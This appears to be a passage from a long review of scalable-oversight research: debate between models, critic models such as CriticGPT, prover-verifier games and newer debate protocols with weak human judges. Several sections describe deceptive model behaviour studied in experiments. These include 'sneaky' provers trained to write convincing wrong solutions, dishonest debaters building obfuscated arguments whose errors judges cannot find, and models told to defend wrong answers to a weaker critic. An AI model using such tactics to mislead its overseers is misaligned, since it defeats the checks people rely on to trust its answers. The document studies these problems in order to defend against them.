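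The judge must also be able to assess each step without the rest, and a false conclusion must come from at least one false step. But a diagnosis may rest on many weak signs, none of them decisive. A debater could state how strongly the signs together support the diagnosis and let the opponent challenge any part of that summary. Irving and colleagues say that this works when the pieces of evidence can simply be added together, but they aren't sure that it works in general. Sometimes no single step contains the error. Suppose that Alice explains a forecast as a sequence of twenty independent events, each with a 50% chance. Every event is plausible, but the chance of the whole sequence is about one in a million, so Bob can't win by challenging any single event.

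Finally, training has to produce models that debate well. Irving and colleagues describe a possible failure in which both models become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and are then beaten by a model that starts lying again.

### The comparison with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a problem requires. They replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which questions this program can settle with different kinds of help.

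On its own, the judging program can settle only questions that it can work out quickly. If one powerful model gives it an answer with supporting evidence, the program can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the solution to a sudoku. With two perfect debaters who can take many turns, it can settle any question that a computer could answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation took. This includes questions about perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on its length.

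In the formal version, $q$ is the question, $H$ is the judge's program, and $x_0, x_1, \ldots$ are the debaters' statements. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is a statement such that" and marks Alice's turns. The symbol $\forall$ means "for every statement" and marks Bob's.

| Help for the judge | Condition for a "yes" | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ | P |
| One model's evidence | $\exists x_0\, H(q, x_0)$ | NP |
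| Evidence and one objection | $\exists x_0 \forall x_1\, H(q, x_0, x_1)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| A polynomial number of turns | $\exists x_0 \forall x_1 \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots)$ | PSPACE |

The theorem covers every problem $L$ in PSPACE. For each one, there is a polynomial-time judge $H$ and a number of turns $n$, polynomial in the length of $q$, such that

$$q \in L \iff \exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1$$

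The correct answer is "yes" exactly when Alice has a way of arguing that wins whatever Bob says. The proof is short because this alternation between "there is" and "for every" is a standard way to characterise PSPACE.

A debate about counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a claim without checking all of it. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many lie in each half, and she answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice keeps splitting the range Bob challenges, and Bob keeps choosing the part where she has counted one prime too many, until she has to claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13 and rules for Bob, having only added small numbers and tested one candidate. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for ranges too large for the judge ever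 to check in full.

They call these results analogies because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a winning move. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note that a variant with cross-examination reaches an even larger class, NEXP. They add that it is still unclear whether debate works when the debaters' computing power is limited, as it always is in practice. The theorem shows that debate can work in principle with a weak judge, but it leaves open whether actual models can play well enough.

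### Borrowing the opponent's expertise

Proponents think debate suits expert subjects because the judge doesn't have to learn the subject. Suppose Alice defends the potassium explanation with the false step 3, that insulin makes the kidneys excrete potassium. A judge without medical training doesn't know whether this is true. Bob replies that doctors use insulin to lower potassium in patients whose kidneys have failed, and quotes a treatment guideline. The judge still doesn't know how insulin works, but can see that a treatment that works without functioning kidneys can't depend on them. Bob supplied the expertise by knowing which fact would expose the error. Alice may respond that insulin acts on both the kidneys and the cells, but this is no longer the step she set out to defend.

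Irving described a similar test between people. Two debaters who knew quantum computing argued before a judge who had some technical background but didn't know the field. They debated whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A debater who gives a false definition loses as soon as the opponent points to the Wikipedia page. If a debater claims that a suitable algorithm exists, the opponent can demand to see it and look for the mistake, until the dispute is about algebra that the judge can check. The honest debater has no proof that such an algorithm is impossible, but wins because the opponent can't produce the algorithm.

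In some subjects the judge may not understand the disputed words. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of several thousand pages in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729 is the first mistake. Bob defends the lemma, and the dispute narrows to whether a certain "free functor" is unique. Both debaters accept three other statements, and the functor's uniqueness follows from them by simple logic. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that it follows and rule against Alice. She can't move on to another objection, because she committed herself to the location of the first error. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. Courts offer a partial precedent, since expert witnesses regularly explain technical matters to juries that have no training in the field. Irving and colleagues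 suggest studying when such arguments reach the truth and when they fail.

### What Irving and Bowman want from debate

Irving wants debate to approximate the conclusion a person would reach after thinking about a question for a very long time and considering every counterargument. He expects this to be possible because he doubts that there is "magic in decision making" and thinks someone with a better answer should have some way of explaining why it is better. He allows that the explanation may be a rationalisation rather than the real reason, which would make it unfaithful but not necessarily incorrect.

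Samuel Bowman, who led the first sandwiching experiments, puts more weight on the judge's own understanding. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described the goal as using language models to reliably answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. He would accept many debates ending without a result if the confident verdicts were right. Even if one debater argues much better than the other, the judge should stay at 50% until that debater has given fully satisfactory reasons. Debaters back their claims with evidence that the judge can inspect, such as scientific papers or code to run. Bowman expects successful debates to look much like proofs, which would make them long and expensive.

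An audience member asked why researchers don't copy peer review, in which authors argue for what they believe and reviewers look for problems. Bowman answered that we can't assume a model believes what it chooses to argue. He compared debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect and the two sides present opposing cases. Another listener asked what happens if both debaters miss the same error. Bowman said the judge must verify the evidence and the logic, not just notice that one side did better. His version therefore depends less on the opponent than Irving's does, but it covers fewer questions. Bowman acknowledges that his approach fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. Irving's 2018 proposal was meant to cover such cases through a single line of argument. Bowman also says that "none of this works" if people have blind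 spots that no training can remove.

Bowman wanted to test debate on GPQA, the question set that GPQA Diamond Plus later drew from. Earlier experiments had used short stories that only the debaters could read, but in a long debate they would eventually quote the whole story, and the judge could then read it directly. With GPQA, a physicist can spend half an hour searching the web about a chemistry question and still do poorly, so even in a long debate, the judge needs the debaters' expertise.

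In 2025, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, set out the more limited aim of using debate in training to keep a model's errors below a known rate, for settings where a few errors do little damage. The human judge would rule only on the final sub-problem. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for a system's safety on this basis. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that no current method of scalable oversight definitely works at scale. He also said that adversarial back-and-forth between models stops working after a few turns, whereas the explanation with 1,024 steps needs ten turns.

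## The case for a single critic, or for explanations built to be checked

If back-and-forth between models stops helping after a few turns, much of what a judge gains from a debate may come from the first good objection. A single critic can supply that objection without a full debate. In the comparison with complexity theory, one model presents evidence and a critic makes one objection, which is thought to settle fewer questions than a full debate but more than an unopposed explanation. Other researchers would also do without a full debate, but by training models to write arguments that a weaker reader can check.

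### How a critic works

A critic helps if confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. A layperson reading the false potassium explanation has no particular reason to look up step 3 until a critic objects to it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an early critic on short summaries that answered a question about a text. People wrote summaries, criticised summaries written by models, and judged whether the models' criticisms were valid. The researchers then trained a single model to imitate people on all three tasks. Because the same model wrote the summaries and the criticisms, any information it had about a mistake when writing a summary should also have been available when criticising it.

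In the main experiment, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary, and some of them also saw eight criticisms from the model. Those who saw the criticisms listed about 50% more flaws. They found flaws in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for those who didn't see them.

A longer list may just contain more bad objections, so the researchers also used summaries in which human writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The researchers judged 71% of the objections valid with the critic and 73% without it. People found more real flaws with the critic, but they also raised more invalid objections, in about the same proportion. They could settle any objection by going back to the text, so the critic mostly saved them reading time. The experiment is little evidence about judges who have all the evidence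 but can't evaluate it.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review computer programs. Most of its training data came from the following procedure:

1. A contractor edits a model-written program to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as a reviewer would.
2. The contractor tries the bug on an existing critic, which should miss it in at least one of three attempts.
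3. The contractor, who knows where the bug is, rates several critiques of the altered program.
4. The researchers train a reward model to predict these ratings, and then train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to compare them with. Critics therefore still need to be trained on marked errors.

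Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on bugs that models had made themselves. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. Those reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues say that better reviewers surely exist, but these were the people whose judgements OpenAI was using to train its models.

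The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second reviewer disagreed as strongly only 6% of the time. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

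### Invented flaws

Both critics are now old, but the main problem with them isn't specific to old models. A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs and also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating many critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest total of

$$\text{reward-model score} + k \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

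A larger $k$ favours longer critiques, which miss fewer problems but contain more false claims. The researchers didn't know which value would help reviewers most. At every value they tried, critiques written by people contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model's.

A person can check the critic's claims. When contractors deleted or edited comments in CriticGPT's critiques, the revised critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and contained fewer invented ones. A programmer can run the code to see whether a bug is real, but a layperson has no such test for Ben's objection that a patient who has lost potassium couldn't have a normal blood level, and may reject a sound explanation because of it.

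A model can also filter criticisms. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs to estimate whether a criticism was valid, and used the estimates to put the most promising ones first. This catches careless objections, but a model that has learned something false about insulin will probably approve an objection based on it. Another check is to let the first model answer the critic, but this starts to turn the method back into debate, and a 2026 experiment found that rebuttals added nothing to a first critique.

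An explanation may still be wrong even if a critic points out no flaws. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could describe the flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap closes as models grow. A critic may be able to recognise that an answer is bad and still fail to name anything wrong with it.

### Critics on expert questions

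*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) provides more recent evidence from simulations. One model answers an expert question and breaks its case into checkable claims. A second model, acting as both critic and judge, can challenge the weakest part of the case, accept the answer or reject it. The first model may revise its answer during the exchange. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions.

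| Answering model | Critic | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
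| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, both critics stopped most wrong answers but failed to accept a third or more of the right ones. A pair of Gemini models made only eight mistakes there, too few to judge the critic. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have challenged only the claims it partly understood. A critic that works on one set of expert questions can be useless on another, and nobody would notice without an answer key.

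Zhang and colleagues also instructed Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 such defences, and 18 of 198 when the researchers also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep its defence convincing. These rates are low, but they cover only two simple strategies. The simulations also scored only final answers, so a critic that rejected a wrong answer for Ben's kind of reason got full credit.

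### Prover-verifier games

A critic works with whatever explanation it is given, whereas in the prover-verifier games that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, the explanation has to suit its reader. A powerful but untrusted model, the prover, must convince a weaker but trusted one, the verifier. The game should be complete, meaning that a suitable prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of an incorrect one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that accepts everything makes the game complete and one that rejects everything makes it sound.

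Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, turned this idea into a way of training language models. Let $\pi(x)$ be the solution that the helpful prover writes for problem $x$, let $v$ be the verifier's score between 0 and 1, and let $\text{correct}(x, z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Completeness means that for every problem $x$

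$$\text{correct}(x, \pi(x)) = v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$$

Soundness means that for every problem $x$ and every prover $\pi'$ of the same kind as the helpful one

$$\text{correct}(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$$

Real models can only approximate this, so the helpful prover's solutions should usually be correct and accepted, and misleading solutions should rarely be accepted.

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round of training went as follows:

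1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong.
2. The researchers train the verifier to score the right solutions above the wrong ones.
3. They train the prover in two roles, which the prompt assigns at random. The helpful prover earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that it scores highly.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data. The next round starts again from the original models, with only this data changed.

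The last step gradually makes the verifier harder to fool, because a trick that worked in one round becomes a training example in the next. OpenAI's account of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives the example of a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover writes that five times nine is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic is right, but it wrongly makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya and gets 75 for the father's age. A reader now has to compare the solution with the problem to find the mistake.

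The exact reward mattered. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The version that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A solution fits the prover's role if it is right and the prover is helpful, or wrong and the prover is sneaky. Any solution that is less persuasive than average gets −1, so this reward puts persuasiveness ahead of fitting the role. A reward with the opposite priority trained worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under that reward the two roles settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

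### What legibility gains and costs

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways at once, and finally became largely unintelligible, while the answers stayed right. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less heavily optimised ones. After training in the game, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's and were right more often, but according to OpenAI, accuracy rose only half as much as with training for correctness alone. Researchers call this shortfall the legibility tax.

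Solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, which is surprising because the verifier was not trained on human judgements of clarity. The effect depended on the difference in size between the prover and the verifier. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and when it was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable. The game also produced a sneaky prover whose errors became harder for people to spot with each round, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

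The bigger limitation for checking explanations is that training counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the known one. The potassium explanation ends in the right answer despite its false step 3, so a helpful prover would earn full reward for it if the verifier found it convincing. A correct answer is reasonable evidence of correct steps in grade-school arithmetic, where a false step usually spoils the answer, but it is much weaker evidence for a yes-or-no question in medicine. The method also needs known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one fairly easy dataset.

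The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any form and training a second to make the result readable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this approach by training a solver only for correctness and a "translator" to rewrite the solver's rough work as a clear proof. The faithful translator is prompted to keep exactly the same reasoning and answer as the rough work. A sneaky translator is given the true answer and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different one. If the rough work contains a false step that doesn't affect the answer, a faithful translator that follows its instructions will reproduce the step in clearer language, which might at least make it easier to find.

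### Accepting only what passes a check

Even a well-trained verifier guarantees nothing about a particular explanation. Zhang and colleagues work out when a person can have such a guarantee. In their protocol, the person questions the model about a fixed claim and checks the details it supplies. Only passed checks count towards acceptance, however persuasive the rest of the conversation is, and a single failed check leads to rejection.

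Their running example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. She then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

Each check comes with two bounds. The first, $q$, is the highest probability that the check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly. This must hold whatever the model writes. The second, $c$, is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly, so mistakes happen with probability at most $1 - c$. In the worst case every botched check passes, which gives a combined bound of

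$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q)$$

The person's evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk of accepting a false claim that they chose in advance. The theorem states that if the bounds hold in every round, then for every false claim and every strategy the model might use,

$$\Pr(\text{the person accepts}) \le \delta$$

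This holds even if the person can stop at any time. A second theorem covers true claims. If an honest model gives an adequate reply in round $m$ with probability at least $a_m$, and $K$ passed checks are enough to reach the threshold within the time available, the person accepts with probability at least

$$\prod_{m=1}^{K} a_m c_m$$

Suppose the person never makes a mistake and each of five independent checks passes a false claim with probability at most 0.2. The probability that all five pass it is then at most

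$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 1 in 3,000. If the person carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, $\bar{q}$ rises to 0.28 and the probability for five checks to about 0.0017. That is still small. But the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives all five checks is now only $0.9^5$, or about 59%, even if the model always replies adequately. Each further check makes it harder for a false claim to get through and gives a true one another opportunity to fail.

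### When the checks are not independent

Now suppose the person checks five statements from a medical explanation against the same outdated guideline, which hides the error in one false explanation out of five. Each check alone still passes a false explanation with probability 0.2, but when the first check passes because the guideline is outdated, the other four pass too. The probability that all five pass is therefore 0.2, which is 625 times the probability for independent checks. Five questions to the same model about its own answer could fail together in the same way.

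The theorem doesn't assume independence, but it rules out this case by requiring the bound $q$ to hold in each round given everything that happened before. With the shared guideline, a false explanation that passes the first check passes the second with probability 1, so the bound of 0.2 doesn't hold for the second check. The organiser avoids this by drawing a fresh requirement each time from a complete list. She can also follow up on suspicious replies, as long as she keeps making random draws with a fixed probability and counts only the protection from those draws.

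Random checks are weak evidence when the list is long. For a schedule with 100 requirements, an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time and wants a 5% risk of error needs more than 300 passed checks. For the explanation with 1,024 steps, one of them false, a reader who never errs would need about 3,070 random draws to reach the same risk, three times as many as it takes to read every step once. The best argument for keeping the second debater is that an honest opponent who knows where the error is can lead the judge to it in ten rounds.

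A single model suffices when one error makes many different checks fail. To verify the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both the original matrices and the claimed product by the same random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the product is wrong anywhere, the results differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with doing the whole multiplication by hand for the same effort. Under their assumptions, the chance of accepting a false product is at most 3.3% with the five checks and at most 6.2% with the full multiplication. The second bound is higher because people make mistakes in long calculations. Nobody has measured the mental effort these assumptions describe. If the full multiplication were half as burdensome as assumed, it would also meet the 5% target.

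Most expert explanations resemble neither example. A layperson can ask whether insulin works in patients without functioning kidneys, but no one can quantify how often that question would expose a false explanation. Zhang and colleagues offer no method for getting such bounds from ordinary conversation, and no people took part in their experiments. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

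### Machine-checked proof

If a proof is written in Lean, the checking program replaces the judge. In the notation above, $q$ is 0 and $c$ is 1 unless the program has a bug, so one check is enough, no matter who wrote the proof or whether they were trying to deceive anyone.

Experts still have to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone sets out to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean will certify the proof even though the theorem is no longer about primes. To catch the mistake, a mathematician has to read the statement and every definition it relies on, but can skip the proof. That is usually far less reading, though the reader must know what the definitions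 should be.

The certificate also covers only the formal proof. A prose explanation that the model supplies alongside it can contain a false step even when the formal proof is valid. Mathematicians who want to reuse the idea in another problem will probably work from the prose, and have to check it as they would any other informal proof.

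## The sceptical case: false arguments whose error nobody can locate

Debate's advantage over random checks depends on an honest opponent who knows where the error is. But an opponent can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. In a trick proof that 1 equals 2, for example, some step must be false because the conclusion is false, yet every step can look fine.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found the same problem in 2020, when they tested debate on hard questions with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. These are called obfuscated arguments, and they are the main reason to doubt that debate will work on the questions where people need it most.

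### Why the honest debater loses

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating a physics question. Bob has worked out that the answer is 9. Alice says 7 and supports it with a derivation of 100 steps that uses a different method. One step is false. Bob's own solution tells him that her derivation must fail somewhere, but it has no steps in common with hers, so it doesn't tell him where. If all the steps look equally plausible to him and he may challenge one, he picks the false step with probability

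$$\frac{1}{100} = 1\%$$

In the other 99% of debates, the judge checks a true step and rules for Alice. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because Bob has to guess each time which half contains the error.

Bob could present his own derivation instead. If it is also too long to check, the judge has two contradictory arguments that both look sound. Bob could also insist that there is an error he can't find. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument, so the judge would have to either reject every long correct argument or accept every obfuscated one.

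Alice may not know where the error is either, because she can try many derivations and keep one that happens to end in 7. Questioning her therefore may not expose the error, and training that rewards her for winning will reinforce this strategy.

The theorem behind the 2018 proposal does not address this problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find any error. According to Li and colleagues, Barnes showed that the existing protocols would fail when the debaters were equally strong but had limited computing power, which is true of two copies of any real model.

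Nobody knows how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. Irving thinks that oversight experiments since 2020 have lacked the power to detect them, so their absence from recent debates is weak evidence that they are rare. He hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets that test for the problem directly. Most of the progress so far has been theoretical. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind worked on all three of the protocols that follow.

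### Making both sides follow the same instructions

Doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, doesn't let Alice choose her own method. Both parties start from written instructions for answering the question, which may call for human judgement at some points. Alice follows the instructions and reports the result of each step. Bob can now work through the same 100 steps, find the first one where her result is wrong, and ask the judge to check it.

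People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the protocol also has a version for uncertain judgements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out as follows, with every result written as a 1 or a 0:

1. Alice states the probability that the next result is a 1, given the earlier results on which it depends.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number. The rules combine the two so that neither side controls the outcome, and the next result is a 1 if the combined number is no higher than Alice's probability.
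3. Bob lets the result stand or stops the debate.
4. If he stops it, the judge estimates the disputed probability from repeated samples. Bob wins if Alice's figure was off by at least $1/(4d)$.
5. If he never stops it, the last result decides the question.

Here $d$ is $150K$, rounded up, and $K$ measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small changes in the probabilities along the way. The judge needs

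$$r = 192\,d^2 \log 100$$

samples. This number doesn't depend on the length of the computation, which is a real theoretical achievement. But with $K = 1$, Alice's figure may be off by less than 1 in 600, and the judge needs more than 19 million samples. If the disputed step is a human judgement, that means 19 million independent answers to one question. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and when human answers don't vary, a single one is enough.

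Most of the work falls to the debaters. If a claim depends on 99 sub-claims, each of those on 99 more, and so on for three levels, there are 970,299 questions at the bottom. The judge answers only one, but the debaters have to work through the whole tree, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases. The instructions must also exist, and for many expert questions nobody can write down a procedure that leads to the answer. Bob's short solution to the physics problem, for example, might have come from an insight that no procedure would have produced.

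### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, lets Alice choose how to break her claim into sub-claims and no longer requires Bob to find the error. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. Alice then disputes one of his probabilities, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

This works only if small changes in Bob's probabilities don't change the conclusion, a condition called stability. The 100-step derivation isn't stable. If Bob gives every step a probability of 100%, the conclusion is certain. If he gives each one 99% and treats them as independent, the probability of the conclusion is

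$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

A dispute about whether a step deserves 99% or 100% is almost impossible to settle, yet here it decides the debate.

The guarantee for this protocol has two weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so a debater may still gain by lying on a few of them. Also, although Bob has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, the reply depends, possibly in a complicated way, on which strategy Alice uses, so in training Bob might have to learn a new reply for each one.

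In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of problems without these weaknesses. Each level of the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her answers must support the claim under a rule that everyone accepted at the start, such as "the claim is true if most of its sub-claims are true".
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately.
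3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim.

At the bottom level, the judge answers the one question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches.

One example is a social-science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Suppose everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. Bob doesn't know which ones, but if he checks one of the 66 at random, the chance that it is false is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

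If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false answer would be enough to overturn the majority. Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50. The protocol lets him reject this argument for being too sensitive, even if he finds nothing false in it.

### How Bob calculates the sensitivity

Li and colleagues borrow a measure called fractional block sensitivity, written $\rho$. Call a set of sub-claims critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that the weights in every critical set $B$ add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

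$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every critical set } B$$

Bob then draws sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false answers form a critical set, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights therefore sum to at least 1, and Bob draws one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. He can do this without knowing which sub-claims are false, as long as he understands how the conclusion depends on them.

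With 66 supporting papers out of 99, $\rho$ is about 3.9, and with 50 supporting papers it rises to 50. In the 100-step derivation, every step must be true, so each step is a critical set by itself and $\rho$ is 100, which again gives Bob a 1% chance.

If the sensitivity is at most $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, a false claim loses a single debate with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times would give about a 95% chance of catching the false claim. The judge would give 191 answers, compared with 970,299 if it answered every question at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each split.

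Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about the judge only by asking questions. When every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker who is right with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ needs at least

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$$

answers. In the example, 95% reliability takes at least 58.

| Protocol | Arguments it covers | Guarantee |
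|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Computations that both debaters can carry out in full | Holds for each question |
| Prover-estimator debate | Stable arguments | Holds on average, with replies that depend on Alice's strategy |
| Li and colleagues | The same stable arguments | Holds for each question, with one fixed strategy for Bob |

Honesty is a dominant strategy in the new protocol, meaning each debater does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But the incentive can be weak. Although an honest Alice always wins, a lying Alice in the example may win up to 63 of 64 debates, so developers would need to repeat debates many times before the difference had much effect.

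### What the proofs leave open

Many ordinary explanations have the structure that the new protocol penalises. All five steps of the potassium explanation are necessary, so its sensitivity is 5, which is manageable, but the sensitivity of the 1,024-step explanation is 1,024. Repeatedly dividing that explanation into halves lowers the sensitivity to 2 per level, but it takes ten levels to reach a single step, so the total is $2^{10}$, which is again 1,024. A limit on sensitivity strict enough to save work over reading the whole explanation would reject it even if it were correct.

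Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should distrust an argument that fails if any piece of its evidence is wrong and that relies on fuzzy human judgement about each piece. This is convincing for medicine or social science, where a careful author can usually offer several independent lines of evidence, but much less so for mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a long proof. A formal proof in Lean seems a better answer there.

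Stability is also not enough by itself, because Alice has to know the correct answers to her own sub-claims. Irving explains that without this requirement, one could use algebra to re-encode any problem so that it appeared to have plenty of independent evidence, and then call it stable. Nobody knows how many expert questions have a stable breakdown that a model can find and answer, and no theorem settles it.

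All three protocols treat the human judge as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer, and they count that answer as the truth. Doubly-efficient debate allows for random variation between answers, but not for a mistake that most people would make, so a dishonest Bob could steer the debate to a question that the judge gets wrong. A computer could make the random draws instead of Bob, but Alice would still choose how to split the claim, and she could look for false sub-claims that the judge will accept.

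Li and colleagues suggest that looking inside the black box, as some classical results about proofs between computers do, might lead to a stronger protocol. With people, this would mean reading the code of human judgement, which they consider implausible. They leave open whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### Knowledge that a model can't put into words

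Even with a perfect judge, debate can reward the wrong answer if a model can't articulate its reasons for the right one. Recchia and colleagues imagine a debater that is given an incomplete document on a complex topic and has to convince a judge which word is most likely to come next. Its best estimate may come from many statistical patterns and contextual cues that it cannot list. If another word is easier to defend, training on debates may teach the debater to choose that word instead.

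Suppose the model's internal estimates, 60% for "however" and 25% for "therefore", are accurate. "Therefore" is easy to argue for because the previous sentence looks like a premise. If judges accept the argument for "therefore" 60% of the time and the argument for "however" 40% of the time, a model trained to win will learn to say "therefore", even though "therefore" is right less than half as often as "however".

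Recchia and colleagues think the same thing could happen wherever pattern recognition outperforms explicit reasoning, and more often as questions get harder. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is about to deteriorate without being able to point to a particular sign. A junior colleague who cited the patient's normal test results would have the better argument. Saunders and colleagues' early critique models showed signs of a similar gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it.

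Irving expects that a better answer can be explained somehow, but the proofs don't support this for tacit knowledge. They assume that Alice can break her claim into sub-claims and answer each one. If she can't, the theorem about honest debaters doesn't apply.

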